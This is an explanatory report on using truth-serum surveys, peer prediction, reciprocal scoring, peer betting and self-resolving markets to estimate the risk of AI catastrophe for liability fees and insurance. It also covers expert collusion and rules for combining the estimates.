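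If developers make up only 40 of the 200, their false answers lower the mean by 1.8 percentage points and the fee by $18 billion. They have less influence on the median, which would equal the estimate of the independent expert about 38% of the way up from the lowest, rather than the middle one.

Independent experts would still have a reason to answer honestly, even if they knew that the developers would not. In the strong-or-weak example, suppose that 20% of the panel always answers "low" and everyone takes this into account when predicting. An independent expert with a high estimate still gains 0.23 points by being honest, down from 0.30, and one with a low estimate gains slightly more than before. But the developers' answers still count in the mean, so they would still lower the fee.

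Independent experts are also hard to identify. A professor may depend on a grant or computing time from an AI company, and a doctoral student may hope to work for one. The field is small enough that academic and industry experts often work together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has 37 authors from insurers, brokers, universities, research institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI. One works at both Anthropic and Yale Law School. Trout is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. He discloses this and says that he finished the research for his 2025 paper before joining and that the company did not fund it.

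Experts with no connection to AI companies may want a high fee because it would serve a policy aim, such as a moratorium. If one of them believes the risk is 10% but reports 50%, the mean rises by 0.2 percentage points and the fee by $2 billion. The same respondent could lower the fee by at most $500 million, by reporting zero, but could raise it by up to $4.5 billion, by reporting 100%. If the fee depends on the mean, a few opponents of AI could therefore outweigh many developers. The median removes this imbalance, which is a better reason to use it than its effect on a single false answer.

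Trout concedes that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry, so excluding everyone with an interest would leave a panel that knows little. The agency could instead ask respondents to disclose their employment, funding and shareholdings, and calculate the fee with and without each group. If removing the developers raised the estimate from 2% to 6%, the agency would know that the fee depended on its choice of panel, but not whether the developers were lying or better informed.

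### Fines and whistleblowers

Trout would fine respondents who collude and reward people who expose them. To deter collusion, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the colluders gain. If collusion saves a developer $18 billion and has a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be more than $180 billion. Many developers could not pay that, just as they could not pay for the disaster itself.

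Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, so smaller fines can be effective. A $10 million reward is small compared with that $18 billion saving, but it is far more than the roughly $1.8 million that an employee who owns 0.01% of the company would gain by staying silent. A conspiracy among 40 people would work only if all of them refused the reward.

But this works only if there is something to expose. Managers may never tell their staff to lie if everyone already understands that a high number would be costly. Companies can also press one another to keep quiet without agreeing on a false story. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to emerge. Trout describes how other nuclear operators then pressed the two to settle. An investigator would also need to distinguish collusion from colleagues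 giving the same answer because they have seen the same evidence. Large rewards could tempt people to report such honest agreement as collusion.

### Banning private polls

Trout would also forbid participants from running their own surveys beforehand. Knowing the likely result would weaken their incentive to be honest and make collusion more profitable.

The ban would stop a developer from polling the panel, but not from reading surveys that others publish. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If an agency planned to ask about disasters of that size, its respondents could already look up an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes its panel's estimates. The ban would still have some value, because these surveys have different respondents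 and questions and so reveal less than a poll of the actual panel would.

The fees would also reveal the survey's results. If the agency announces that the harm is $1 trillion and charges a developer $50 billion, anyone can work out that the mean estimate was 5%. Delaying publication of the survey would not help once the fees were known, and developers would reasonably object if new questions in each round led to different fees for similar training runs.

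This could make honest answers too expensive for the agency to buy. In the earlier example, where published surveys had narrowed the possible shares to 42% and 38%, an expert gained only 0.0035 points by answering honestly. The agency would have to pay about $130 billion per point to outweigh a saving of $450 million.

### From a survey to an industry insurer

Trout no longer considers judgment-proof companies the main problem. In 2025 he tested whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that he thinks private insurers could cover. Many start-ups could not, but the largest companies have assets worth hundreds of billions. This surprised him, and he now puts more weight on the race for market share, the temptation to rely on other companies' safety research, and the overconfidence of young companies. But a company that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to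 pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the original argument for government cover remains.

Trout now recommends requiring a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of private insurance against specific catastrophes. They could not buy it from subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Insurers told him that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects them to offer little cover far above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly.

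A mutual insurer deals with the conflict of interest differently. Its members pay for one another's accidents, so a developer that helps a rival understate its risk may later have to pay part of the rival's claim. This gives members a reason to be candid even if nobody scores their answers, though only about losses the mutual could survive. Membership also requires developers to discuss their risks with one another, which makes it harder to run a truth serum survey in which the same people must answer independently.

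Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. They expect the largest risks to need other arrangements, such as a mutual for developers or a government backstop for losses beyond what private insurers can cover.

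CSIS suggests having developers and their insurers bear the first losses, followed by a fund that the whole industry pays for, with the government covering only what remains. Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, also proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophes, to give them a reason to watch one another. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Trout notes that US law has made nuclear operators share the cost of major accidents since 1975, but they set up effective self-regulation only after Three Mile Island.

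Government cover may be some way off. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no large AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but wait for data on AI losses before setting its terms. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. That may be right about ordinary accidents, but it does not solve the problem of pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

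Trout is still working on that problem, but his later plans do not mention the truth serum. In a 2025 paper, he suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help a government set its premiums, but says they need considerable work. In a 2026 project for MATS, a research training programme, he is looking for ways to price a federal backstop for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. He expects to modify "prediction markets and peer prediction mechanisms", and calls this forecasting problem the critical challenge. Peer prediction means paying people by comparing their answers with other people's, so the truth serum remains a candidate. Another version of the project would consider replacing risk-based premiums with required security measures.

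## Turning the answers into one estimate

A truth serum survey produces a distribution of answers and a score for each respondent, not a single probability of catastrophe. The surveyor has to choose a rule for combining the answers, and Prelec's theorem does not specify which one. When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, the choice can change the result tenfold.

Having experts answer in ranges adds to the uncertainty. In the earlier invented example with six logarithmic ranges, the mean would be 2.9% if every expert's real estimate was at the bottom of their range, and 17.2% if every estimate was at the top. The surveyor can avoid this problem by asking each expert for an exact figure after they choose a range, although the truth serum does not reward experts for choosing that figure carefully.

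### Means, medians and odds

Suppose five experts give exact estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, all invented. The mean is 12.2% and the median is 1%.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. The surveyor multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.0102. Converting that back into a probability (0.0102 divided by 1.0102) gives about 1.0%.

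| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.4% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a tiny estimate can affect it as much as a large one, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) avoids a similar problem in superforecasters' predictions by replacing 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9%. These replacements are too crude for rare catastrophes. If the lowest of the five experts had said zero, replacing it with 0.1% would give a combined estimate of 1.6%, while replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.4%.

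The mean is the natural choice for a fee based on expected harm. If the government thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe is $122 billion. A fee based on the median would be $10 billion.

Means also add up correctly when the survey asks about separate risks. Suppose one expert gives 1% to catastrophic misuse of AI and 5% to loss of control, a second gives 5% and 1%, and a third gives 1% to each. If only one of these catastrophes can happen, their totals are 6%, 6% and 2%. The median is 1% for each risk but 6% for the total, so a developer charged for each risk separately would pay a third of what it would pay if charged for the total. The means are 2.33% for each risk and 4.67% for the total.

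One extreme answer can move the mean a long way, whether or not the respondent is sincere. A compromise is to discard the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, which gives 3.7% for the original five experts. Some evidence suggests that discarding information reduces accuracy. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compared ways of combining estimates in 12 experiments on subjects such as grocery prices and trivia, and the mean had smaller errors than the median in ten of them, though none of the experiments was about very rare events.

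The median makes more sense for a safety threshold. Suppose a regulator will allow a training run only if the risk is below 5%. The median is below 5% whenever most experts' estimates are, so using it amounts to a majority vote. Three of the five experts gave estimates below 5%, so the run would go ahead. A regulator who thinks a catastrophe is much worse than a needless delay could instead require 80% of the estimates to be below 5%, and would then stop the run.

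A funder setting research priorities may care more about whether a risk is nearer 0.1% or 10% than about its expected harm. The geometric mean of odds suits this purpose because it uses every estimate without letting the highest dominate. It is also easy to update, since evidence that doubles every expert's odds doubles the combined odds too. The mean doesn't update as consistently. Doubling each expert's odds and then averaging the probabilities gives 17.4%, but doubling the odds of the original mean gives 21.8%. The funder should also look at the spread of estimates. If all five experts had said 1%, the median would be the same, but there would be less disagreement for research to resolve.

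### Surprisingly popular answers

The prediction question also lets us choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, call this the "surprisingly popular" answer. It is closely related to the answer with the highest information score, but they calculate it with the ordinary average of the predictions.

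The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

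Giving more weight to confident people would not solve the problem. Prelec and his colleagues prove this with a model that compares the question about Philadelphia with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
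| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The answers and confidence levels are identical, so no rule that uses only those could get both questions right. The predictions distinguish them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge.

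The art prices are the closest parallel to AI risk. Each person knows that few works sell for more than $30,000 and allows for that when guessing, so a vote counts the same knowledge many times. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by classing a work as expensive when only about 25% of people did. Experts who all start from the knowledge that catastrophes are rare might outvote a justified warning in the same way.

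Later results are weaker. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues reproduced the original findings, but that the rule did not significantly beat majority voting in their own study. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that the rule beat every alternative at predicting American football results. They then published a correction for a coding error, and in the corrected results the rule did slightly worse than media experts. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, also studied football and found that the rule was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for majority voting and 55.6% for voting weighted by confidence. Among people who did well on a test of football knowledge, all three methods were right about 60% of the time.

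The rule may add little when everyone is an expert. In the original study, its advantage among dermatologists was not statistically significant, and Scientific American's *Hive Mind* suggests that this was because their knowledge varied less than an ordinary crowd's. The rule may also be unsuitable for combining the answers of AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about such models, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote.

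### Why the rule does not give a probability

The surprisingly popular rule works by finding the people who know the answer to a question, such as the capital of Pennsylvania. But nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. If the surveyor asked that as a yes-or-no question, the rule would select "yes" or "no", and a government could not calculate a fee from either.

If the surveyor offered ranges of probability instead, the rule would choose one of them. In the first worked example, it would choose "above 10%", because 20% of experts gave that answer and the group predicted that only 8% would. That would be the right choice if those experts had evidence that the others lacked, but not if they were more pessimistic to begin with. Researchers can mark answers about state capitals to find out how often the rule is right, but they cannot do this for estimates of catastrophic AI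 risk.

Prelec and colleagues suggest adding the words "given current evidence" to questions about the future. The correct answer is then the one the panel's combined evidence supports, for example that the risk is above 1%. This helps only if the experts share a prior, because otherwise there may be no single answer for the rule to select.

A newer method has the same limitation. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) ask people for a probability and for the average probability they expect others to give. In an invented example, an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% expects an average of 8.4%, and one who puts it at 5% expects an average of 4.35%. Each expected average combines the average if a catastrophe is coming and the average if it is not, weighted by the expert's own probability. Solving for those two averages gives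 30% and 3%. If the panel's actual average is 5%, which is closer to 3%, the method's answer is that there will be no catastrophe.

In an experiment on the prices of digital collectibles, this method did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. It can also handle more than two possible outcomes, whereas Chen and colleagues say the surprisingly popular rule is guaranteed to work only for two. But the method assumes that a large panel's combined evidence reveals the truth, and that most people's evidence is nearly independent. Chen and colleagues warn that the second assumption is unreasonable when everybody relies on the same few noisy news sources.

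### Correcting for shared information

Honest answers alone do not show how much evidence people have in common. Goel, Reeves and Pennock give an example with three coins in *Collective Revelation*. Alice and Bob each see two of the coins and report one head and one tail. They must have seen at least one coin in common, but nobody can tell from their reports whether the three coins show two heads or two tails.

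Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use predictions to correct for this. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, is

2 × average estimate − average prediction

Unlike the surprisingly popular rule, it produces a number that can serve as a probability.

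Suppose every expert has read the same report, which points to a risk of 2%. Each also has private evidence, which points to 6% on average. They give the two equal weight, so their average estimate is 4%. An expert whose own estimate is 4% expects colleagues' private evidence to point to 4% on average, so expects their estimates to average 3% (halfway between 2% and 4%). The minimal pivot is 2 × 4% − 3%, or 5%.

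The best estimate from a very large panel would be 6%, because the report is one of hundreds of pieces of evidence but gets half the weight in every expert's answer. Rilling proposes a correction twice as large, called the neutral pivot, which gives exactly 6% here. He proves that in large groups this is the largest correction of its kind whose expected squared error is never higher than the mean's, provided that people's information has the structure he assumes.

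Two other methods use the same predictions. Palley and Satopää's knowledge weighting weights each person's estimate to bring the average closer to what the group's combined evidence supports. Peker's surprising overshoot method finds the share of people who predicted an average above the actual one. If 30% did, it uses the 70th-percentile estimate. The table, calculated from Rilling's results, shows how much each method changed the typical error compared with the mean.

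| Task | Minimal pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, all with private evidence | −29% | −30% | −30% | −30% |
| Grocery prices | −7% | −8% | −7% | −13% |
| Calories in food | −5% | −6% | −4% | −9% |
| Basketball, last 16 teams | −2% | −3% | +0.5% | −3% |

The neutral pivot beat the mean in all 12 experiments and had the smallest error of any method in eight of them. But its gains were largest when the experimenters controlled what everyone knew, and smallest for real forecasts.

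In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. With small probabilities, pivoting can also produce impossible results. If experts' estimates average 1% and they predict an average of 2%, the minimal pivot is 0% and the neutral pivot is −1%. A government that used either would charge no fee, despite the experts' mean of 1%.

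These corrections also assume that any gap between estimates and predictions comes from shared information, but experts may instead be misjudging their colleagues. For the language researchers' question about scaling, the average prediction was 47% and the actual share was 17%, so the minimal pivot gives −13%, which is impossible for a share. A surveyor should therefore report a corrected estimate alongside the ordinary one.

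### Giving some respondents more weight

The surveyor could also give more weight to people with high truth serum scores. In theory, these people best anticipated the distribution of answers, but that doesn't mean they know the risk.

The effect can be large. Suppose the three groups in the first worked example (40%, 40% and 20% of the experts) give exact estimates of 0.5%, 5% and 20%, for a mean of 6.2%. If the surveyor then weights each person by the ratio of their answer's actual share to its predicted share, which is the information score before taking the logarithm, the highest group's share of the total weight doubles from 20% to 40%, and the mean rises to 9.9%. Coordinated respondents who earn high scores would also gain influence over the result, so a surveyor should not use these weights to set a fee.

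Scores based on other people's answers can still help to identify good forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) divides the known indicators of forecasting skill into five groups, roughly in order of strength. Past accuracy comes first, and closeness to the group's consensus second. Expertise, including qualifications and publications, comes last, although it is what surveyors usually look at when recruiting a panel. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy.

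Using only the best forecasters may not improve the combined estimate much. Lehmann describes a study that ranked people with five scoring methods related to the truth serum and discarded the bottom 90%, which slightly improved accuracy in many sets of forecasts. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen for their closeness to the consensus were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. Using small groups would save money on recruitment, but this result isn't evidence that they are more accurate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), scores for forecasters' written reasoning predicted which forecasts would be accurate, but using those scores to select forecasts barely improved the combined estimate, especially when it was a median.

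A panel on AI risk will have some questions with known outcomes and others that will stay open for decades. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, propose ranking people on both together, using a proper scoring rule for the first kind and proxy scoring, which rewards closeness to the group's combined forecast, for the second. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* reports that proxy scores compare well with ordinary accuracy scores when there are few questions.

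Lehmann says that in data from two past tournaments, the combined ranking predicted people's eventual accuracy better than their record so far did. The advantage was greatest early on, when few outcomes were known. But the proxy scores were very informative in one tournament and almost useless in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

Adding a question about catastrophe would hardly change the ranking. If the consensus is 2%, an estimate of 0.01% has a squared distance from it of 0.0004 and an estimate of 5% has one of 0.0009, whereas a forecaster who gave 20% to a cyberattack that then happened has a squared error of 0.64. The ranking would therefore depend on the other questions, and skill at those may not carry over to catastrophic risk. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters had the best general records but were among those who most underestimated AI progress.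 Proxy scoring also penalizes anyone who disagrees with the consensus for a good reason.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend measuring how well people predict one another's judgments as a supplement to accuracy scores. The surveyor can similarly publish an estimate from the highest-ranked forecasters alongside the unweighted one.

### What to publish

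Surveyors should choose the main combining rule before they see any answers, and say why it suits the decision. Otherwise they could try several rules and keep the one with the most convenient result. The report should then include:

- **The full distribution of estimates.** This means the number of people in each range and, where possible, the anonymous exact figures, so that others can apply a different rule.
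- **The predictions.** Readers need the average and the spread of predictions for each answer, both overall and among the people who gave that answer. Without these they cannot calculate the scores or check for a common prior.
- **Differences between groups.** Suppose safety researchers average 15% and engineers average 3%. A panel with equal numbers of each has a mean of 9%, but one with three engineers for every safety researcher has a mean of 6%. Separate results let readers adjust for who took part.
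- **The result under each rule.** The list should include the mean, the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric mean of odds and any corrected or weighted estimate. If the survey sets a fee, the report should also give the fee that each rule would produce.

The surveyor needs to merge very small groups before publishing the results, because a table showing that the only respondent from a particular company answered 50% would identify that person. Even if the surveyor withholds the detailed figures to protect the next round, anyone who has to pay a fee should see the results under every rule together. When the fees range from $10 billion to $122 billion depending on the rule, choosing the rule is a policy decision that the government should defend as such.

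## Choosing between the truth serum and other methods

Suppose a surveyor wants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from the answers of about 100 experts. The surveyor can take the mean or median of their estimates without having used the truth serum to collect them. The alternatives are to ask the experts without any special payment rule, or to use one of several other rules that might reward honest answers, most of which are easier to explain than the truth serum.

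### Plain questioning

Under plain questioning, every expert gives a percentage and receives the same fee whatever the answer. The fee gives experts no reason to lie or to be honest, though some may have outside reasons to mislead. The surveyor relies on people's preference for telling the truth, which is often strong, as it was among the players on fixed pay in the Halloween experiment. Plain questioning needs no common prior, no minimum panel size and almost no explanation. Its weakness is that experts are not paid more for thinking carefully, which takes time.

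Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, measured how much this matters. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Everyone received $5, and each of three groups had five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third they were awarded by lottery. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower figures are better.

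| How participants won a prize | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery (plain questioning) | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

Rewarding people for matching the outcomes and rewarding them for matching the superforecasters both improved accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The prize money was the same in every group, so the improvement came from what people had to do to win it. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than matching the outcomes but still better than the lottery.

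A paid method for AI experts therefore has to beat a cheap benchmark that is not much worse than the alternatives. The experiment also tested only how carefully participants answered, since they had no reason to lie about the price of oil.

### Rewarding closeness to other estimates

The group that tried to match the superforecasters used a form of reciprocal scoring. To survey 100 AI experts this way, the surveyor would divide them into two groups of 50 and pay each expert more the closer their estimate came to the other group's median. Proxy scoring is similar, but compares each estimate with the average for the whole panel. Both methods can be explained in a sentence, and both let the surveyor collect exact percentages and pay the experts as soon as the survey closes. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, because an expert who has studied the evidence expects others who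 have studied it to reach a similar answer.

The main objection is that both methods can reward guessing the consensus. In the earlier example, every expert has read a report that points to a risk of 2%, and gives it the same weight as their own private evidence. An expert whose private evidence points to 10% honestly estimates 6%. This expert expects colleagues' private evidence to point to about 6% too, so their honest estimates should average about 4%, and 4% is the answer that pays best. If the others also adjust their answers this way, the best answer falls to 3%, then 2.5%, and eventually to the report's 2%, at which point the answers no longer reflect any private evidence.

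Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. They also assume that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If the shared report is added to their model, a bigger prize can make the answers worse. If the private evidence averages 6%, honest estimates average 4%. The reported estimates average 3.3% if experts care equally about the truth and the prize, and 2.4% if they care nine times as much about the prize. The truth serum doesn't pull answers toward the shared estimate in this way when its assumptions hold.

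Under a logarithmic rule that pays $50 a point, the expert in the example would gain only about 20 cents by answering 4% instead of 6%. But an expert who made a careless error of the same size would lose just as little.

Respondents may also agree on an answer that took no effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these outcomes is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, only the last remains an equilibrium.

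AI experts don't meet the second condition, because the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration still disagreed widely after working together for eight weeks. The argument also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. If 49 people in a group of 50 write 5% and one diligent expert writes 12%, the median is still 5%, so the other group has no reason to work harder.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely, so that evidence known to one team will probably reach the other. If each of a team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. For an unpublished result from an AI company, each member's chance might be 1%, and the team would then miss it 61% of the time.

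The experiment in the table is weaker support for reciprocal scoring than it looks. Participants had to match the answers of superforecasters, who were competing to predict the real outcomes. As Lehmann points out, participants may have thought those answers were close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than matching a group like their own. No comparable panel exists for human extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths, and the teams' medians were similar. But the teams were paid for agreeing, so the similarity is poor evidence of accuracy.

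The evidence on proxy scoring is also limited. Proxy scoring improved judgments of unlikely events in the study by Atanasov and colleagues. Lehmann also describes a 2018 study of film revenues by Court and colleagues, in which people did better than random guessing when their pay depended on how close they were to the median. The same people were much more accurate when their pay depended on real outcomes, but those questions were different and may have been easier.

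In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted other people's, and only the predictions affected their reciprocal scores. This removed the incentive to distort their own estimates, but gave them no reward for reporting those estimates honestly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. That does not show that the lower estimates are right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view will predict the group well even if the whole group is wrong.

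### Choice-matching

In choice-matching, the surveyor pairs the question nobody can check with one that will soon have an answer. Experts might first say whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. They would then forecast whether AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2030. In 2031, the surveyor would score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Half of each expert's pay would depend on their own score, and half on the average score of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100.

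Experts can expect to earn more by answering honestly if those who share a view of the long-term risk also make similar forecasts for 2030. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worried experts, who answer "above 5%", all give the smaller disaster a 40% chance, and everyone else gives it 15%. A worried expert thinks 40% is right, so expects the worried group to score better. At $50 a point, a worried expert would expect to lose $4.58 by giving the other group's answer, and an unworried expert would expect to lose $3.72 by doing the same.

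The assumption that the two views go together fails for experts who expect catastrophe to come without warning. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, but gives the smaller disaster only a 15% chance, earns more by claiming to be unworried. This is a respectable view among AI experts, and the payments would penalise those who hold it for reporting it honestly.

A surveyor who can't wait until 2031 could make the second question a prediction of how colleagues will answer, as in the truth serum, but the incentive to be honest would then be smaller. In the strong-or-weak example, an expert with a high estimate would gain about 0.06 points by being honest, even if all the pay depended on the group's score, compared with 0.30 under the truth serum.

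There is little evidence that choice-matching works in practice. Lehmann describes a study in which Zawojska and Krawczyk asked people in Warsaw how much they would pay for solar panels, and paired this with a decision about giving money to reforestation. The method requires that people who would pay more for the panels also give more to reforestation, but only 54% of people thought this was the case, and 25% thought the opposite. Choice-matching changed the answers, but nobody could say whether the new ones were more honest. It also made people feel that they understood the survey less well.

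### Bayesian markets and peer betting

Peer betting replaces the prediction question with a bet. The surveyor asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at least 5%?", and announces the share of experts expected to say yes. Someone who says yes earns money if the actual share is higher, and someone who says no earns money if it is lower. A Bayesian market works almost the same way, but respondents buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of people who buy it.

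In the strong-or-weak example, the expected share of high estimates is 40%. Suppose that experts with high estimates should say yes, and that the surveyor pays $1 for each percentage point above or below 40%.

| Expert's real estimate | Share of "yes" this expert expects | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | +$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| Low | 33% | +$6.67 | −$6.67 |

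The bet also rewards research. An expert who has done none expects 40% to say yes, and so expects to earn nothing from either answer. Research that produces a high or low estimate is worth $8 on average. To justify research that costs an expert $100, the surveyor would have to pay $12.50 per percentage point, and an honest expert could then lose up to $250. Under the truth serum, the surveyor would have to pay $740 a point to create the same incentive, and an honest expert could lose about $580.

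The method also works with fewer people. In a panel of ten, experts with high estimates would earn about $21 more by answering honestly, and those with low estimates about $7 more. In a very large panel, the gains would be about $20 and $13.

However, the surveyor has to announce a suitable share. If it were 30% in this example, experts of both kinds would expect the actual share to be higher, and everyone would say yes. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) suggests using the result of an earlier survey, or 50% for a new question if nobody has reason to expect either answer to be more common. Experts need to agree on the expected share, though they don't need a common prior. The pessimists and optimists in the earlier example don't agree on it, so they would bet according to their starting views and ignore their test results, just as they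 would under the truth serum.

Precise public information also weakens both methods. If everyone knows that the share is either 42% or 38%, an expert with a high estimate gains only about 20 cents by betting honestly.

Experts could also collude. The rules cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, but 99 experts could agree to say yes and pay one colleague to say no. After compensating that colleague, each would have about $58, compared with an average of $8 for an honest panel.

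*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) proposes bets that do not require a common prior. In one version, people bet on whether an item they know about will get a higher rating than a randomly chosen one. That could suit a survey that ranks many AI risks, but a survey about a single catastrophe has no other item to compare it with.

Among the methods that don't use outcomes, peer betting has the best experimental evidence that it motivates effort. Baillon and colleagues asked people which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles the experimenters had selected. Participants could guess immediately or first complete a tedious task to see a marble from the selected box, as Lehmann describes. Paying people for being right raised the proportion who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much. The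 experimenters didn't assure participants that honesty pays, so the experiment tested the payment rule itself.

In a second study, people admitted to more breaches of pandemic guidelines under peer betting than for a flat fee. But they said they understood the survey less well, and a separate experiment with a Bayesian market found no effect on honesty. Estimating catastrophic AI risk would also be much harder work for experts than uncovering a marble.

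A yes-or-no answer does not give a probability, but the surveyor could ask about several thresholds, such as 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and count how many experts put the risk above each. A much longer list would be tiring. Lehmann notes that in one study such lists took people twice as long as typing a number, and more of them dropped out.

### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market collects and combines the estimates at the same time. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which experts answer one after another, and each can see every earlier forecast. After each answer, the market has a small chance of closing. The surveyor then pays most participants according to how much they moved the forecast toward the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee.

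If q is an expert's forecast, p is the forecast before it and r is the final one, the expert's score is

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

At $50 per point of score, an expert who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% gains $4.77 if the final forecast is 20% and loses $1.96 if it is 2%.

The final forecaster has seen everybody else's answers, so an honest expert can treat the final forecast as a stand-in for the truth. A false answer may mislead the final forecaster, but Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is still the best choice if enough people with independent evidence answer after the expert.

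The number of later experts needed depends on the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example of tests on methods of controlling AI, their formula requires 23. If the shares of alarming results were 50% and 40% instead of 60% and 20%, it would require 364. The surveyor has to pay these later experts a flat fee, so with evidence that weak, everyone in a panel of 100 would get a flat fee, as in plain questioning.

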